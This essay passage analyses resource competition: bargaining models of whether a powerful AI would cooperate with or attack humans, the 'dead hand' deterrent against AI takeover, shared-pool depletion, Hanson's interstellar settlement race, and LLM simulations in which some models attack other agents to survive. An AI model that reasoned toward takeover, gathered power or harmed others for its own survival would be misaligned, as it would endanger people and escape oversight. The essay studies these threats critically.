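| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
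| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

As p approaches 1 and c₁ approaches zero, peaceful divisions still exist because war is costly to B, but all of them give A almost everything. In the last row, if B needs 1% of the resources to survive, no peaceful division leaves it enough unless A cares what happens to B.

Trade adds a term to the same formula. If dealing with B is worth g more to A than replacing B would be, B can keep up to (1 − p) + c₁ + g. If A dislikes gambles, it will also settle for less than p − c₁, which leaves more for B. B might also raise A's costs on purpose. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources after a successful AI takeover. If it would reliably destroy 5% of all resources, B could keep about five percentage points more.

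They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to cooperate. It would need weapons that were cheap, left resources intact, and worked too fast for people to respond. It would also have to gain nothing from human labor. In the formula, however, these conditions are a matter of degree. An AI that would lose 2% of everything in a war and gains another 1% from trade has a self-interested reason to leave people about 3%, but not 10%.

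Trade may also change the balance of power that made it worthwhile. An AI that earns money can buy computers, influence or weapons, which raise p and lower c₁. Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They also argue that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights, so trade would at worst delay the conflict. This follows from their payoffs, but it would not hold for an AI that people could have kept under control and that became a threat only because it was free to accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI so close to being a threat could probably gain resources without legal rights, for instance by persuading people to help it.

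### Shared pools

Rivals can also waste resources without attacking each other. Suppose five companies fish a lake that holds 100 fish. Any fish they leave this season will double in number by next season, when the companies will divide the stock equally and close down. A company that leaves one fish adds two to next season's stock but gets only a fifth of them, or 0.4 of a fish, so it does better to catch the fish now. All five reason this way, so they empty the lake and get 20 fish each, although waiting would have given them 40.

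A single owner would wait and catch 200. In general, an agent leaves a unit in the pool only if growth, after discounting, multiplies the unit's value by more than the number of agents that will share it. A single owner will wait for any increase, while the five companies will wait only if the stock grows more than fivefold. Each company satisfies the marginal condition, but it doesn't count the fish that the other four lose.

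Agents with modest wants avoid depleting a shared resource only if their combined use stays within what the resource can renew. For example, five companies might share a lake of 100 fish, where the fish left after each season double before the next. If each company wanted 10 fish a season, 50 would remain and double to 100, so the companies could continue indefinitely. If each wanted 15, 25 would remain and double to 50, which is fewer than the 75 the companies would want the next season.

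The companies could agree on quotas if someone could enforce them, or divide the lake with fences so that each kept all the growth in its own part. But a company could instead try to take the whole lake. Sole ownership is worth 200 fish and a place among the five is worth 20, so a company would be willing to give up as many as 180 fish to exclude the others, which is more than the lake now holds. Competition over a shared pool therefore makes acquisition wasteful for the group and gives each member more reason to seek exclusive control.

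An agent that stores energy until the universe is colder has to guard the store from rivals or use it early.

### A race to settle the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) models interstellar settlement as competition for unowned resources. Colonists launch "seeds" toward "oases", such as stars. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land gets each one. Colonists have varied aims, and each colony decides for itself how long to stay and what to launch. Hanson concludes that, after a long time, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose lineages travel at the highest sustainable average speed.

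The number of new colonies that each colony can found is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources it has built up (after the cost of a launch facility), C is the cost of each seed, and A is how many seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. At the leading edge, G falls to 1. If colonists there were multiplying, some could leave earlier or fly farther, found fewer colonies, and still pull ahead of everyone else.

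Suppose that only one seed in 1,000 survives a trip of 50 light-years, which takes 100 years. One group stays at each star for 100 years, just long enough to build 1,000 seeds, so it advances 50 light-years every 200 years. Another stays for 300 years to build a comfortable society before moving on. After 2,000 years, the first group has gone 500 light-years and the second 250, so the first has already taken every good star ahead of the second. But the first group has used everything it produced for launches and lost 99.9% of its seeds on the way.

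Hanson finds that growth at the oases roughly matches these losses. He also finds that colonists at the frontier would accept far fewer seeds if those seeds were tougher. A trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

In another essay, *The Great Filter*, he adds that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce become outnumbered. This selects for behavior at the frontier more than for final goals. An agent that wanted to build libraries could race as fast as any other if it waited to build them until it had secured the territory, but it would fall behind if it built them along the way. The race therefore strengthens instrumental convergence, since agents with different goals have to act alike to keep up.

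But the race does not necessarily use up everything. Colonists in a hurry skip oases where they would grow too slowly, and Hanson suggests that this could leave large quiet regions full of unused resources, with lone oases like ours among them. His model also implies that colonists would not leave their home system until its economic growth had slowed, because until then they would gain more by staying to build more seeds.

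The outcome depends on having many generations for selection to act on. *Space races* notes that Hanson's model has many generations because trips are short, whereas a long-range plan like Armstrong and Sandberg's uses limited resources and has few generations. Competition within the expanding civilization might still change its strategy. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that our descendants might plunder the frontier or treat it sustainably, depending on how strongly they coordinate. An enforceable division of the stars would remove the reason to hurry, as fences do in the lake.

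*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that evolution may favor cooperation instead. If each additional unit of a resource is worth less to its owner, a rich agent loses little by sharing, while fighting risks the units it values most. Agents then gain less by racing, but, as with other reasons for restraint, a single agent that doesn't hold back could still take whatever the others left.

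### Language models in simulated scarcity

Researchers have started to test how AI systems behave when resources run short. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents that gather food on a grid. Each agent uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but told them in the prompt that they could share energy or "attack and kill" another agent to take its energy.

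In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. An agent that stays still uses one unit per step, so a successful attack roughly doubles the time it has left. A second version adds one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it is a player in a simulation game. The table shows the proportion of trials in which each model attacked or shared.

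| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in a "game" | Shared in a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

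Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models absorb a survival instinct from human writing, and that larger models are more aggressive. The table gives little support for the second claim, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one when the prompt mentioned a game. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

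The prompt also suggests the behavior the experiment measures. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results in preliminary tests with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, but attacking was still one of a few listed options. As with the hypothetical gambles, a model's choices may reflect only what it learned from similar texts, here survival stories.

When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini settled down once they had enough energy and the population had reached its limit, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Exploring is not the same as accumulating resources, but abundance alone did not lead every model to keep moving.

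GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tests depletion more directly by having agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each group consists of five copies of the same model, which privately choose how much to take each month. They can talk between harvests. If the stock falls below five units, it collapses and nobody can take any more. In the original study, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%.

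The models in that study are now old, and they may have failed because they could not work out how much the stock could bear, not only because of greed. The researchers also tried telling the agents how much they could take without shrinking the next month's stock. If this hint helps, poor prediction caused at least part of the failure. The hint would make no difference in the lake example, because the five companies already know that they are destroying the stock.

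*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim to study how relationships among agents affect cooperation. Teams have three or five members, and the five-member teams may be linked in a chain, star or tree. Each condition runs five times for up to 12 simulated months, with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. All members of a team use the same model, so that differences in ability do not create leaders or exploiters. This control is sensible, but it makes the agents evenly matched, so such experiments cannot show what a model would do if it could take everything at almost no risk.

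A prompted simulation can show that a model knows how to compete for resources and sometimes does so when the prompt allows it, but not that the model has a lasting goal that more resources would serve. The model also loses nothing real when its character starves. A more informative experiment would vary an attack's chance of success and the energy it uses while keeping the story the same. If the model attacked more often only when the expected gain rose, it would probably be weighing gains against losses, as the bargaining model assumes. If its attack rate stayed the same, it would more likely be following the story.
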